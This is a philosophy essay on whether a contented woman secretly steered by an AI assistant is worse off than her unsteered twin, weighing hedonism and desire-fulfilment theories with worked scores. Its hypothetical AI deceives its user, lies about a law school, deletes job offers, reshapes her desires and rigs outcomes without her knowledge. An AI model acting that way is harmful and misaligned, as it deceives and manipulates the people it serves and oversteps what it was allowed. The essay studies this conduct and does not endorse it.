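# What theories of well-being say about contented people secretly steered by an AI

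## A contented person secretly steered, and three accounts of her good

Well-being, in philosophy, is how well a person's life goes for that person. Everyday use ties the word to health, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* uses it more broadly, for whatever is ultimately good for someone and makes her life worth living from her own point of view. Philosophers have disagreed since antiquity about what that is. Some hold that only pleasure counts. Others hold that a life goes well when the person gets what she wants. Still others hold that certain things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. For most lives these views hardly differ in practice, because people tend to enjoy getting what they wanted, and most of them want friends. The views give different answers when a person is content with her life but mistaken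 about it.

An AI could secretly steer a great many people into such lives. If it shaped their choices, nobody ever found out, and they felt satisfied, would they be worse off?

Whether a steered life is good for the person living it is a narrower question than whether it is a good life. Heathwood's *Happiness and Well-Being* gives the example of a student, Korva, who can either give up factory-farmed meat or go on eating it. If she gives it up, she loses some of her health, her pleasure in food and her closeness to friends. If she goes on eating it, she rarely thinks about the matter again and feels fine. If the moral reasons against eating such meat are strong, giving it up makes her life morally better but worse for her. A life can also be meaningful, or show excellence at chess or the trombone, in ways that leave the person living it worse off. So even if a steered life is undignified,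 or steered votes harm a democracy, it doesn't follow that the life is worse for the person living it. Moral complaints against the AI don't settle the question either, because manipulation can be wrong even when it benefits its target, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) points out.

Basic goods are good for a person in themselves, while instrumental goods are good for her because of what they bring about. Heathwood tells them apart by imagining the thing without its usual effects. If a woman wins the lottery and immediately loses every penny in a foolish investment, the win seems to have done her no good, so winning was only instrumentally good. Steering can have good or bad effects. It might keep someone out of a miserable marriage, or cause her years of distress once she learned of it. The philosophical dispute is about whether steering is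 good or bad for her apart from those effects.

### Mara and Nell

Mara is a schoolteacher. She likes her work, loves her partner, votes in every election and, when she thinks about her life as a whole, is content with it. She believes she chose all of this herself. In fact, the AI assistant she uses to read the news, look for jobs and arrange her social life picked the career, the partner and the candidate, and steered her until she settled on each. Neither she nor anyone else ever finds out.

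Nell's life feels exactly like Mara's at every moment. She too teaches, loves her partner, votes and is content, but nobody secretly directs her choices.

Nell is influenced too. Friends advised her, advertisers tried to persuade her, and every shop she entered had placed products at eye level to catch her attention. Defenders of nudges, which are subtle and non-coercive pushes towards better choices, sometimes argue that deliberate framing cannot be manipulative because every choice has to be framed somehow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds with the example of a man on a crowded train who uses the unavoidable jostling as cover for shoving a rival for a job out of the door. Some bumping was inevitable, but that does not excuse the shove. Likewise, the stray influences in Nell's life do not put her in Mara's position. Mara was covertly steered, meaning that another agent directed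 her choices and hid the fact. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, whose account the same entry discusses, call an influence hidden when its target is not consciously aware of it and could not easily become aware of it. Mara's case goes further because she never becomes aware of the steering.

Philosophers also disagree about whether a machine without intentions can manipulate anyone. The entry describes an algorithm that tests variations of a website and keeps whichever ones increase a target behaviour, such as voting for a certain candidate. Perhaps this is manipulation only in a loose sense, or perhaps the fault lies with a careless designer. Mara's AI selects an outcome and acts until she reaches it. The question can stay open in her case, because theories of well-being assess how this affects her life, whether or not the AI has intentions.

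Mara's case is also milder than the best-known examples. Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, imagined a device that would give a person any experiences she liked while she floated in a tank. He later described a man who never finds out that his friends only pretend to admire his art, his partner is unfaithful and his children detest him. Mara's pupils really learn, her partner really loves her, and she acts in the real world. She is mistaken about how she came to have this life. Her case is a harder test because a reader who pities Nozick's man may be unsure about her.

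### Four channels of steering

An AI can steer a person's choices by several routes, and some may be objectionable under a given theory of well-being while others are not. In *Manipulative Actions* (1996), Robert Noggle compared a manipulator to someone adjusting the levers of a machine, and named belief, desire and emotion as the three levers inside the victim. An AI that also controls a person's surroundings can steer her in other ways too. For Mara's case, it is convenient to separate four routes.

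The AI gives Mara some false beliefs and selects the facts behind others. It falsely tells her that a law school she was considering has closed its applications. Before an election, it shows her accurate reports of one candidate's failures and leaves out the other's. Those reports are all true, but the AI has shaped the overall picture they give her.

*Arranged options.* The AI deletes two job offers before Mara sees them and books her onto the evening course where she will meet her partner. It need not alter anything in her mind, and she reasons well about the choices she has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this kind of manipulation with an example from Joel Rudinow. A man who wants a bed in a psychiatric ward fakes a suicide attempt in front of a police officer, who believes him and takes him in. The psychiatrist sees through the act, but her hospital's rules require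 her to admit anyone the police bring in as suicidal. The man deceived the officer, but he got the psychiatrist to admit him by leaving her no other option.

*Altered desires.* At twenty, Mara wanted to travel and had no interest in children. Over two years, the AI chooses what she reads, what music she hears and when to praise her, until she wants a settled life in a classroom. Heathwood gives a more drastic example in *An Opinionated Guide to “What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best”*, his commentary on the classic essay named in its title. A billionaire offers you a new city, new friends and a new career, none of which appeals to you, together with a pill that will gradually make you want them all and stop you missing your old life. You would know about the pill, whereas Mara doesn't know about the steering. Changes of emotion, Noggle's remaining lever, also belong here when they work by changing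 what Mara is drawn to.

*Arranged results.* Mara applies for a job and gets it because the AI has quietly persuaded the stronger candidate to withdraw. In this channel, her options, her desires and her beliefs about the job can all be in order before she acts. The AI interferes afterwards by changing the outcome of her effort, and her success then encourages her to go on as the AI wished.

Nozick's thought experiments raise some of the same issues. His experience machine supplies false beliefs along with the experiences. He also imagined a transformation machine that would turn a person into whatever sort of person she would like to be, and a result machine that would produce in the world any result she would have produced. He was most disturbed that these devices live our lives for us. But his user, unlike Mara, is asked whether to plug in and, with the experience machine, picks the programme.

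### The numbers

A few illustrative figures make it easier to see what each theory implies. Nobody has measured such things, and only the pattern in the figures matters.

| | Mara | Nell |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasure over the whole life | 100 units | 100 units |
| Part of it that is pleasure in things that are false | 40 units | none |
| Desire for rewarding work (strength 8) | has it | has it |
| Desire for a loving partner (strength 8) | has it | has it |
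| Desire for self-direction (strength 6) | lacks it, but believes she has it | has it |

The 40 units of pleasure count as false because they depend on false beliefs. Heathwood distinguishes sensory pleasure, like that of stepping into a warm bath on a cold day, from attitudinal pleasure, which is being pleased *that* something is the case. To be pleased that it is sunny, you have to believe that it is sunny, and you can be wrong. Mara really is pleased that she chose her career unaided, although she did not. Her other 60 units come from things that are as she believes them to be, such as her partner's affection, or from sensations, which are neither true nor false.

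Mara also desires self-direction: she wants her choices to be her own, not secretly directed by someone else. This desire is weaker than her desires for good work and for love, as it probably is for many people, but it is not trivial. She had all three desires before the steering began. The AI may have changed which kind of work appeals to her, but it did not give her the desire for rewarding work.

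Units of pleasure represent intensity and duration, while the strengths of desires are meaningful only relative to one another, so it makes no sense to add 8 on one scale to 100 on the other.

### Parfit's three kinds of theory

Derek Parfit sorted theories of what is best for a person into hedonistic, desire-fulfilment and objective-list theories in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Heathwood calls this the orthodox taxonomy and thinks it covers nearly every theory if each category is read broadly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy agrees that it has become standard, but warns that it can obscure other ways of classifying the theories. For instance, if a pleasure is just an experience that a person wants to continue, hedonism and desire theories become hard to tell apart. Parfit ended by sketching a composite view on which knowledge or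 love benefits a person only when she also strongly wants it.

Hedonism is the theory that only pleasure is basically good for a person and only displeasure basically bad. On Heathwood's account, every episode of pleasure benefits the person who has it and every episode of pain harms her, by an amount that depends on its intensity and duration. The value of her life is the sum of these benefits and harms. Pleasure here includes the pleasures of friendship, mathematics and a job well done, so a hedonist need not care much for sensual pleasure. She need not be selfish either, since the theory is about what benefits a person and does not tell her to pursue only her own benefit.

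A desire theory holds that a person's life goes well to the extent that her desires are satisfied. A desire is satisfied when the world is as she wants it to be, whether or not she feels anything about it or even knows. Satisfying a stronger desire benefits her more. As Parfit pointed out, this theory is too broad if it counts every desire. He imagines meeting a stranger who seems to have a fatal illness and strongly wanting him to recover. They never meet again, and the stranger is cured without Parfit knowing. It is hard to believe that the cure makes Parfit's own life go better. He therefore preferred a version, the Success Theory, that counts only desires about one's own life, as all three of Mara's are.

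On an objective-list theory, certain things are good or bad for a person whether or not she wants or enjoys them. The lists vary. Parfit's examples of goods include knowledge, rational activity and being a good parent. James Griffin's list, as Heathwood reports it, includes autonomy, accomplishment, understanding, enjoyment and deep personal relations, so pleasure can be one good among several. Parfit's examples of bad things are more relevant to Mara, since they include being manipulated and being deceived.

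### Why this case divides them

To test whether something is a basic good, philosophers often compare two lives that differ in that thing and in as little else as possible. Heathwood calls these minimal pairs, and one of his examples is close to Mara's case. Nora's kidnappers put her on an experience machine in her sleep, and it gives her exactly the experiences she would have had if they had left her alone. Mara and Nell make a similar pair. Their lives feel the same and differ only in what produces that feeling. Mara never learns the truth, so she is spared the distress of discovery, which would be an easy reason to call her worse off on any theory.

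The theories disagree about the remaining difference between the two lives. According to hedonism, the lives are equally good because each contains 100 units of pleasure. This fits the experience requirement, the claim that two lives can differ in well-being only if they differ in how they feel from the inside. A desire theorist judges Mara's life by whether her wishes came true, and one of them did not. An objective-list theorist who counts autonomy or true belief as a good would say Mara has too little of it, even if she had never cared who ran her life.

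Parfit discusses a similar case, in which a man strongly wants not to be deceived by other people and wrongly believes that he isn't. On the form of hedonism Parfit considers, the deception is irrelevant because it doesn't affect the man's state of mind. On the Success Theory, it is bad for him because it frustrates his desire. An objective-list theorist can agree that it is bad for him, but would say that people want not to be deceived because deception is bad for them. Nozick takes the objective-list view of contact with reality, which he thinks is important whether or not anyone desires it. He adds that we want, among other things, to actually choose and not merely appear to.

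Mara differs from Nell in three ways, however. Some of Mara's beliefs are false, one of her desires is unfulfilled, and she has less control over her own life. Someone who feels sure that Nell is better off may be responding to any of these differences. One way to find out which is to suppose that Mara never minded who made her choices. Anyone who now thinks she is as well off as Nell was probably reasoning as a desire theorist.

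## Hedonism, on which only felt differences count

A hedonist thinks Mara is exactly as well off as Nell. Mara wanted to run her own life and didn't get to, but on this view that makes no difference, because she never felt the lack. Many people find this hard to accept, so this section first explains why anyone would hold a theory that implies it.

### The case for counting only pleasure

Jeremy Bentham, the English legal reformer, began the first chapter of *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789) by declaring that nature has put mankind under "two sovereign masters, pain and pleasure". He and John Stuart Mill both argued that people want only pleasure for its own sake, so only pleasure is good for them, as Heathwood (2013) explains in *Hedonism*. Even most hedonists now reject this argument. Parents want their children to be happy and fans want their team to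 win, and not merely as a means to a pleasant feeling. The argument also assumes that only what a person wants for its own sake is good for her. That is a desire theory, so a hedonist who relies on it has given up hedonism as the basic account.

More recent defenders of hedonism imagine a life that has the other supposed goods but no enjoyment. Roger Crisp (2003), in *Hedonism Reconsidered*, describes a woman, R, who writes a great novel, makes scientific advances and runs her own life, but takes no pleasure in any of it. Crisp doubts that such a life is worth anything to her. If Nell had chosen her career, her partner and her candidate entirely for herself and found all three joyless, her independence would seem a poor consolation too. The value of pleasure doesn't face the same doubt, since even Kraut (2024), who rejects hedonism, finds universal agreement in modern moral philosophy that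 the felt quality of experience is at least part of well-being.

R's case is not enough to establish hedonism, though. Perhaps independence benefits a person only when she enjoys it. Nell, who enjoys real independence, could then still be better off than Mara, who enjoys an illusion of it. Crisp considers a similar suggestion about enjoying art, and objects that if appreciation can add value alongside enjoyment, it should be able to add some on its own. But things often add value only in combination, as salt improves a soup but isn't good to eat alone.

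Hedonists also argue from the experience requirement. In *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, Bramble (2016) finds it compelling that something with no effect on a person's experiences doesn't "touch" her in the way a benefit or harm must. He argues that if benefits and harms have to be felt, they probably just consist in pleasures and pains.

### Adding up two lives

Bentham held that the value of a pleasure to a person depends on its intensity, its duration, its certainty and its nearness in time. Certainty and nearness matter to someone weighing up pleasures that are still to come. Once a life is over, intensity and duration are what remain. Bentham's instruction was to add up the pleasures, add up the pains and take the difference:

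well-being = sum of (intensity × duration) for all pleasures − sum of (intensity × duration) for all displeasures

Suppose Mara takes pride in having chosen to teach, and this pride has an intensity of 0.5 and lasts twenty years. If duration is measured in years, it contributes 10 units. Nell's pride is just as intense and lasts just as long, so it also contributes 10. The formula has no term for the fact that Mara's pride is based on a mistake. Her 40 units of pleasure in false things count in full, and adding the other pleasures in the same way brings each woman's total to 100, assuming neither has any displeasure. If each also had 15 units of displeasure, both totals would be 85.

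The tie doesn't depend on these figures, because hedonism, as Bramble defines it, holds that any two beings with identical pleasures and pains must be equally well or badly off. Crisp describes a more extreme pair. P makes her major life choices autonomously and has many achievements, while Q spends her whole life on an experience machine that replays P's experiences to her. According to hedonism, they have the same level of well-being, and Crisp admits that most people will recoil from this. But he points out that the things people find missing from Q's life usually come with enjoyable experiences, such as the satisfaction of contemplating one's own self-government. Mara has that satisfaction, because she believes she governs herself.

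### What pleasure might be

Hedonists disagree about what pleasure is, and some version of the theory might conceivably separate the two women even though their experiences match.

On felt-quality theories, an experience is a pleasure because of how it feels. Some theorists think all pleasures share one distinctive feeling. In a guide to experience-based theories, Aidan Mackenzie cites the philosopher Eden Lin's comparison of this feeling to a spice blended into a stew, present throughout but hard to pick out. Others think pleasantness is more like loudness, which a trumpet and a breaking window can share even though they sound quite different. On either view, hedonism directly implies that Mara and Nell are equally well off, because their lives feel the same.

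Bramble, who favours a felt-quality theory, offers an explanation of why deceived people usually do miss out. He discusses a businessman whose family secretly despises him, a case much like Nozick's man with the false friends. Bramble argues that no family could fake affection for years without some effect on the businessman's experiences, even if he never suspected anything. This may well be true of most deceptions about love, but it doesn't apply to Mara, whose partner really loves her.

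Attitude theorists start from the observation that pleasures seem to have little in common. Fred Feldman finds that the warm, drowsy pleasure of sunbathing doesn't feel at all like the cool, invigorating pleasure of a cold beer. Attitude theorists hold that both are pleasures because the person likes or wants the experience while she is having it. Crisp took this view in 2003, although Mackenzie names him as the foremost proponent of the loudness view. Crisp's version requires the person to want the experience for how it feels, so an artist who welcomes the stress of creative work because she thinks it is valuable isn't thereby enjoying it.

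Attitude theories allow two lives to feel the same but differ in pleasure. Bramble points out that a person could gain a pleasure by coming to want an experience she had been indifferent to, even if it felt no different. He thinks this possibility gives hedonists a reason to avoid attitude theories, because it violates the experience requirement. An AI might make Mara want to hear the hum of a classroom in this way. But the change would make her better off, and by just as much if a friend had openly caused it. In the case as described, Mara and Nell like their experiences to the same degree, so they are again equally well off. They also have equal attitudinal pleasure, since Mara is as pleased about choosing her own career as Nell is.

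Critics had called hedonism a doctrine worthy only of swine, because on Bentham's method enough simple pleasure can outweigh any amount of poetry. Mill replied that the calculation should count the quality of pleasures as well as their quantity. He considered one pleasure higher than another if people who have experienced both decidedly prefer it, even knowing that it brings more discontent, and wouldn't give it up for any quantity of the other.

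Philosophers commonly object that Mill faces a dilemma. If higher pleasures are better because they are more pleasant, quality adds nothing new. If they are better because they are nobler, then nobility is a good in addition to pleasure, and Mill has abandoned hedonism. Crisp replies that the qualities of a thing explain how much people enjoy it. A reader may enjoy the wit and syntax of *Pride and Prejudice* more than she could enjoy any amount of iced lemonade, but only the enjoyment benefits her.

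Even if Mill can escape the dilemma, his theory still rates Mara and Nell equally well off. Suppose that 30 of Mara's 100 units are higher pleasures and count double. Her total rises to 130, and so does Nell's. To put Nell ahead, a follower of Mill would have to rank the pleasure of really directing one's life above the pleasure of seeming to direct it. Mill's test doesn't support this ranking. A judge who had lived both lives couldn't tell them apart, so she would have no reason to prefer either as a pleasure. If someone told her which life was which, she might well choose Nell's, but she would be choosing it for the self-direction rather than the pleasure.

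Bramble's own version of hedonism also departs from Bentham's sum, because he thinks a pleasure adds to the value of a life only if it brings something qualitatively new. On his view, the thousandth identical cup of coffee adds nothing in itself, though it may refresh the drinker for other things. A hedonist of this kind could object to an AI that kept people happy with endless repetition, but Mara's pleasures are as varied as Nell's.

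### What a hedonist can hold against steering

Bentham distinguished the value of a pleasure from the tendency of the act that produces it. An act has what he called fecundity if its pleasures are likely to lead to further pleasures, and purity if they are unlikely to lead to pains. Covert steering could have little of either, even if there is nothing wrong with the pleasures it produces.

The obvious danger is that Mara learns the truth. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that this happens halfway through her life. She would lose the remaining 20 units of pleasure in false things and suffer, say, 30 units of distress. A one-in-ten chance of losing 50 units reduces her expected total from 100 to 95. If she never finds out, she still ends up with 100, so the risk alone did not make her life worse.

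She also depends on an AI she can't see or dismiss. Its aims might change, or somebody else might take control of it, and an AI that can quietly find her a loving partner could also quietly cut her off from her friends.

The steering may still have deprived Mara of pleasure. Luper (2009), reviewing Ben Bradley's book *Well-being and Death*, explains that on the hedonism Bradley defends, something is against a person's interests to the extent that it leaves her less pleased than she would otherwise have been. If the AI steered Mara into teaching because her town was short of teachers, and a life of travel would have given her 120 units, the steering left her 20 units worse off. Her tie with Nell shows only that, for a hedonist, being steered isn't bad in itself. To find out whether it harmed Mara, a hedonist has to compare her life with the one she would have led unsteered.

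People also learn what they enjoy partly by choosing badly and trying something else. An AI that steers a whole population might be wrong about what pleases them, and people who don't know about the steering can't tell that it needs correcting. The same error would then affect everyone it steers. For reasons like these, a hedonist can endorse a rule such as "make your own decisions" as a guide to happiness. Crisp calls such rules secondary principles.

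Contented people may also have unpleasant feelings they don't notice. Bramble quotes the philosopher Daniel Haybron on living with a whining refrigerator. After a while you stop noticing the noise, and when it stops you realise for the first time that it was unpleasant and that you have a headache. If Haybron is right, steered people could sincerely report being satisfied while feeling a tension they had never noticed. A hedonist would count that tension against the steering, because it affects how their lives feel.

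Each of these objections depends on somebody feeling worse, or less good, than she could have, so a philosopher can remove them all by adding to the story. Suppose that nobody could ever discover the AI, that its goodwill never fails, that it gives Mara the most pleasant life open to her, that it corrects its own mistakes and that there is no hidden tension. A hedonist then has no complaint to make on Mara's behalf. But nobody could guarantee all of that in practice, so hedonists still have serious reasons to oppose building such a system.

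### Steering that makes people happier

Critics of hedonism also ask us to suppose that without the AI, Mara would have drifted through jobs she disliked and ended up with 70 units. Hedonism then implies that the AI has made her 30 units better off by secretly running her life.

Crisp accepts an even stranger result in a case where a soul in heaven chooses between the life of the composer Joseph Haydn and the life of an oyster, which has only mild pleasures but can last as long as the soul likes. An angel offers to alter the soul's desires so that it would want the oyster's experiences far more strongly, both now and while living as the oyster. On Crisp's 2003 theory, stronger desire means greater enjoyment, and therefore greater well-being. He concludes that the hedonist "must bite the bullet" and accept that the oyster's life could be better for a soul altered in this way. He suggests that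 people resist this partly because they judge it by their own strong preference for a life like Haydn's. The case differs from Mara's because the angel offers the change, whereas her AI altered her desires without asking.

Bramble gives a gentler example in Testy Tom, a grumpy old man in 1964 who despises the Beatles. His wife keeps playing their records, and he can't easily leave the house. To his horror, he catches himself enjoying *Please Please Me*. Bramble thinks the pleasure makes Tom's life better in at least one respect, even though Tom didn't want it. He adds that Tom's wife may have been wrong to impose the music on him, and that the stress may have left him worse off on balance.

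Hedonists can reply to the critics by drawing the same distinction between what benefits people and what others may do to them. Bramble says that even if hedonism is true, it doesn't follow that anyone may force a pleasant life on people. A hedonist can condemn the AI for deceiving Mara and still think that the steering made her better off. This reply is harder for Bentham, who also thought that legislators should aim at the greatest balance of pleasure over pain for everyone affected. If steering produced that balance, he would have no further ground for objecting to it. Someone who thinks Mara has lost something, apart from having been wronged, will also still disagree with the hedonist about how well her life has gone.

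### Other goods of experience

A theory can make well-being depend entirely on experience without being hedonistic. Van der Deijl (2018), in *Is pleasure all that is good about experience?*, argues that the best theory of this kind includes several goods. Someone who looks out of the window in autumn may feel pleasure and also notice, for the first time that year, that the leaves are turning, so pleasure doesn't fully describe the experience. If she watches Ingmar Bergman's harrowing *Scenes from a Marriage* instead of a feel-good film, we would naturally say that she gave up some pleasure for something beautiful and moving. If "pleasure" covered everything valuable in experience, she would just be trading one pleasure for another.

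Van der Deijl proposes that novelty, the experience of compassion and a sense of self-understanding can also add to well-being, provided the person enjoys the experiences that contain them. This lets him answer the complaint about swine, because a simple life can be full of pleasure and still lack these features. Kraut defends a similar view, which he calls experientialism. It holds that well-being consists of many experiential goods, of which pleasure is only one.

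These theories count more things as good than hedonism does, but they also can't support the view that Nell is better off. Van der Deijl counts a *sense* of self-understanding, which Mara has even though she misunderstands how she came to live as she does. If such features add 20 units to Mara's well-being, they add 20 to Nell's, and both women have 120. Changing the list of goods or their weights won't help, because if well-being depends only on how a life feels, two lives that feel the same must have equal well-being.

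A theory can distinguish Nell's well-being from Mara's only if it counts something outside experience. Bramble considers a view on which a person benefits from having pleasure together with actual fame. On that view, someone who lost her fame without learning of it would be worse off, even if her experiences stayed the same. A similar view with self-direction in place of fame would rank Nell above Mara, but it would no longer be a theory on which only experience matters.

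## Desire theories and the unknown frustration of a wish to direct one's own life

On desire theories, something outside a person's experience does affect her well-being. Mara wants to run her own life and doesn't, so on the standard version of the theory she is worse off than Nell, although she never feels the difference. How much worse off she is depends a good deal on exactly what she wants.

### The standard theory and its sum

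On the standard theory, which Heathwood sets out in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, only the facts decide whether a person's desire is satisfied or frustrated. If D(O) means that she desires O, then:

satisfaction = D(O) and O

frustration = D(O) and not-O

Neither formula mentions Mara's beliefs. She believes she directs her own life, but that doesn't make it true. Fehige and Wessels (2019), in *Deception and the Desires That Speak against It*, give the example of Mary, who strongly wants to stay in touch with her real family, possessions and problems. They think this desire is a strong reason not to connect her to a pleasure machine while she sleeps, even if it would give her more pleasure and nobody would ever find out.

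One reason to hold a desire theory is the resonance constraint, the claim that nothing is good for a person unless it connects with what she would find attractive. Heathwood takes the idea from the philosopher Peter Railton and adds that it is hard to believe we could benefit someone by giving her things that will never interest her. The constraint explains why Mara's wishes should matter to how well her life goes, but it leaves open whether she has to notice that they came true.

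The simplest way of scoring a life comes from Heathwood (2005), in *Desire-Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*. Each satisfied desire adds its average intensity multiplied by its duration, each frustrated desire subtracts the same product, and the value of the life is the total. If Mara and Nell hold all three of their desires for equally long, we can leave duration out and add the strengths:

Nell: 8 + 8 + 6 = 22

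Mara: 8 + 8 − 6 = 10

Mara ends up 12 points below Nell because she misses the 6 points that Nell gains and loses another 6 for the frustrated desire. This is the standard result, though some desire theorists dispute that frustration subtracts from well-being, and others think it matters whether the person is aware of the frustration.

Multiplying by duration gives odd results when people change their minds. In one of Heathwood's examples, Ellie spends decades wanting rock music at her fiftieth birthday party, but a month beforehand she starts to find it annoying. Under the formula, rock music can still count as better for her, even though it would make her miserable. This problem does not arise in Mara's case, because she wants to direct her life for as long as the AI is directing it.

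On this theory, steering can still make someone better off overall. Suppose that without the AI, Mara would never have gone to the evening course and would have stayed single while longing for a partner. Her unsteered life would then score 8 − 8 + 6 = 6, so the steering left her 4 points better off. It frustrated her desire to direct her own life but satisfied her stronger desire for a partner.

### Which desires are about one's own life

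As stated so far, the theory counts every desire, so it is open to Parfit's objection about the stranger who is cured without the person who wanted the cure ever knowing. Heathwood reports Shelly Kagan's even odder case of someone who hopes that the number of atoms in the universe is prime. If it is, the theory implies that he is better off.

Parfit's Success Theory excludes such desires by counting only those about one's own life, but almost any desire can be worded so that it seems to qualify. Parfit imagines being an exile who can't communicate with his children. He could say that he wants to live the life of someone whose children's lives go well, but he replies that this isn't really a desire about his own life. He compares the case to one involving Confucius. When Parfit cuts his cheek while shaving, it becomes true of Confucius that he lived on a planet where one more cheek was later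 cut, but nothing has happened to Confucius. So on the Success Theory, if an avalanche kills one of the exile's children, this is not bad for the exile.

The case is different if he raised the children, wanted very much to be a good parent, and made mistakes that later ruined their lives. He has then failed at something he was trying to do with his life, and Parfit thinks this is bad for him even if he never learns of it.

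Suppose Mara reads about a flood in a distant country and hopes the victims are rescued. Their rescue would not change her own life, just as the avalanche did not change the exile's. But her desire for self-direction is about how she came to have her job, her partner and her political choices. The steering therefore frustrates a desire about her own life, as the exile's mistakes did.

Mark Overvold, another desire theorist, proposed a stricter test. As Heathwood explains, Overvold counts a desire only if its object cannot obtain at a time when the person does not exist. Whether Mara's desire passes therefore depends on how it is worded. "Mara makes her own choices" passes because it requires Mara to exist, but "No hidden agent directs Mara" fails because it would be true even if she had never been born. It would be strange if her well-being depended on which of these she happened to have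 in mind, so a defender of Overvold's test would do well to use the positive wording.

Both restrictions may exclude too much. Heathwood points out that a devoted fan seems to benefit when her team wins, though the victory isn't part of her own life. Barrett (2025), in *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem*, suggests instead that only what a person wants for her own sake counts towards her well-being. A father can want his daughter to win an award for her sake or for his own, and these are different desires even though they have the same object and may be equally strong. Parfit presumably wants the stranger to recover for the stranger's sake, so the cure doesn't benefit Parfit.

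Mara probably wants, for her own sake, to choose her career and partner herself. She may want her vote to be her own partly for her country's sake. If 2 of the 6 points are for desires of this second kind, Barrett's version leaves them out, and the scores become 20 for Nell and 12 for Mara.

### What Mara wants when she wants to direct her life

People who say they want to run their own lives can mean several things. Mara might want no hidden agent to direct her. She might want to get what suits her, and assume that she has to choose for herself to get it. Or she might want to be able to change course if she wished. The same steering can frustrate one of these desires and leave another satisfied.

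| Channel | "No hidden agent directs me" | "I get what suits me" | "I could change course if I wished" |
|---|---|---|---|
| False or selected beliefs | frustrated | satisfied if teaching suits her | depends on whether she could find out the truth |
| Arranged options | frustrated | satisfied if the remaining job suits her | frustrated for the jobs the AI deleted |
| Altered desires | frustrated | satisfied by her new tastes | satisfied, but only literally |
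| Arranged results | frustrated if outcomes count | satisfied if the job suits her | satisfied unless the AI would block other routes |

The AI's lie about the law school directed her choice, whatever she thinks of teaching. It is less clear whether she could have changed course. In one sense she could have if a phone call to the school would have exposed the lie, but not if the AI would have intercepted the call. In the election, nothing stopped her from voting for the other candidate, although the AI had hidden from her some of the reasons for doing so.

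A similar distinction applies when the AI arranges someone's options. Mara could not have taken the two jobs that the AI deleted, however much she wanted them, but she was free to skip the evening course it booked for her. Someone who cares about being able to change direction therefore has a complaint about the jobs and hardly any about the course, while someone who wants no hidden director will mind both.

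The third wish, to be able to change course, is hard to apply when the AI alters someone's desires. Mara could still travel if she wished to, because the AI only removed her wish to travel. Many people who want to be able to change course would feel cheated by this, which suggests that they also want nobody to tamper with their desires.

When the AI persuaded the stronger candidate to withdraw, it changed the outcome of Mara's application but not her decision to apply. If she wants only that nobody direct her *choices*, this intervention doesn't itself frustrate that desire, though the AI also used her success to influence what she did next. If she also wants to have earned the job, that further desire is frustrated.

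These differences affect her score. Suppose 2 of her 6 points are for the wish to have no hidden director and 4 are for the wish to be able to change course. If the AI stepped back once she was settled and would let her leave teaching tomorrow, she scores 8 + 8 − 2 + 4 = 18. If it would always bring her back, she stays at 10. If all she ever wanted was what suits her, she scores 22, the same as Nell.

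Mara might also want self-direction only as a means. Heathwood describes a woman who wants snow in the mountains only because she is going skiing there. She has to cancel the trip, so the snow does her no good when it falls. If Mara wants to choose for herself only because she expects to choose well, and the AI has got her the good job and the loving partner anyway, she seems no worse off for not having chosen them herself. For this reason, desire theorists usually count only what a person wants for its own sake, although Heathwood has doubts about the rule. A father who is thrilled by the top grades on his son's report card seems to benefit from them, even if he wants them only for the boy's future.

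Mara may not know which of these things she wants. Fehige and Wessels treat the desires that matter as dispositions to respond in a certain way when imagining something fully, correctly and vividly in a calm moment. Somebody else may predict Mara's response better than she can. A fair test would be to have her imagine a hidden AI that always chose well for her and never stopped her from choosing differently. If she still objected, that would show she wants more than good results and the freedom to choose differently.

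### Whether she wants it if she has never thought about it

Mara may never have considered that an AI could be steering her. Fehige and Wessels don't think this matters, because a purely implicit desire is still a desire. If the thought of being secretly steered would horrify her, she already wants not to be.

But a theory that counts every implicit desire counts far too many. Heathwood observes that each of us has a standing desire not to be killed by a falling meteor in the next three seconds, and he finds it absurd that satisfying this desire should continually improve our lives. The version of the theory he defends therefore counts a desire only while the person is thinking about its object. If Mara thinks about self-direction a tenth as often as she thinks about love and work, its weight relative to theirs falls from 6 to 0.6. With standard scoring otherwise unchanged, Nell gets 16.6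 and Mara 15.4.

Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, narrows the set of desires in a different way. He distinguishes being genuinely attracted to something from wanting it in the behavioural sense, which is just being disposed to try to get it. Warren Quinn imagined a man who is disposed to turn on any radio he sees but finds nothing appealing about doing so. Turning on radios seems to do him no good. On Heathwood's theory, only desires that involve genuine attraction bear on well-being.

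He applies the distinction to a case from Fred Feldman. Lois is taking some children round a museum when she overhears visitors saying how horrible it would be to be eaten by a dinosaur. She agrees, and she would pay more to avoid it than to get almost anything else she wants that day. But she knows that it won't happen, so she feels little about it, and her day is no better than one on which the thought never came up. She has a very strong behavioural desire not to be eaten by a dinosaur, but little or no genuine attraction to not being eaten by one.

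If asked whether she would mind a secret AI choosing her partner, Mara might say "of course" and then think about it no more than Lois thinks about dinosaurs. On Heathwood's theory, that desire would count for little or nothing. Heathwood can still explain why being eaten would be bad for Lois, since she would intensely want it to stop and would lose all the satisfactions of her remaining life. Neither explanation applies to Mara, who never notices the steering and keeps her job and her partner.

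However, Mara also has a broader desire to choose for herself, which is harder to dismiss. She is pleased that she chose her career unaided. Heathwood thinks that being attracted to something while believing that you have it amounts to taking pleasure in it, so her pleasure is good evidence that choosing for herself genuinely appeals to her. An AI can frustrate this desire even if she has never thought about AIs, just as a runner who wants to win can lose in a way she never thought of.

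The weight of the desire then depends on how much self-direction appeals to her, rather than on what she would give up to keep it. If the appeal is mild, say 2 instead of 6, Nell scores 18 and Mara 14. A person who guards her independence out of a joyless sense of duty might lose nothing. Heathwood would compare her to someone who gives a friend the last slice of pizza because it is the right thing to do but still craves it.

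### The desires that deception frustrates

The steering also leaves Mara with false beliefs, and she probably minds being wrong. According to Fehige and Wessels, most people want, about most matters, not to have a false belief, and they want this for its own sake. They argue that a false belief can therefore be part of a harm as well as a cause of one. The lie about the law school might have kept Mara from a career she would have preferred. But even if she would have hated the law, she believes something false while wanting not to, and on a desire theory that is a frustration regardless of the lie's consequences.

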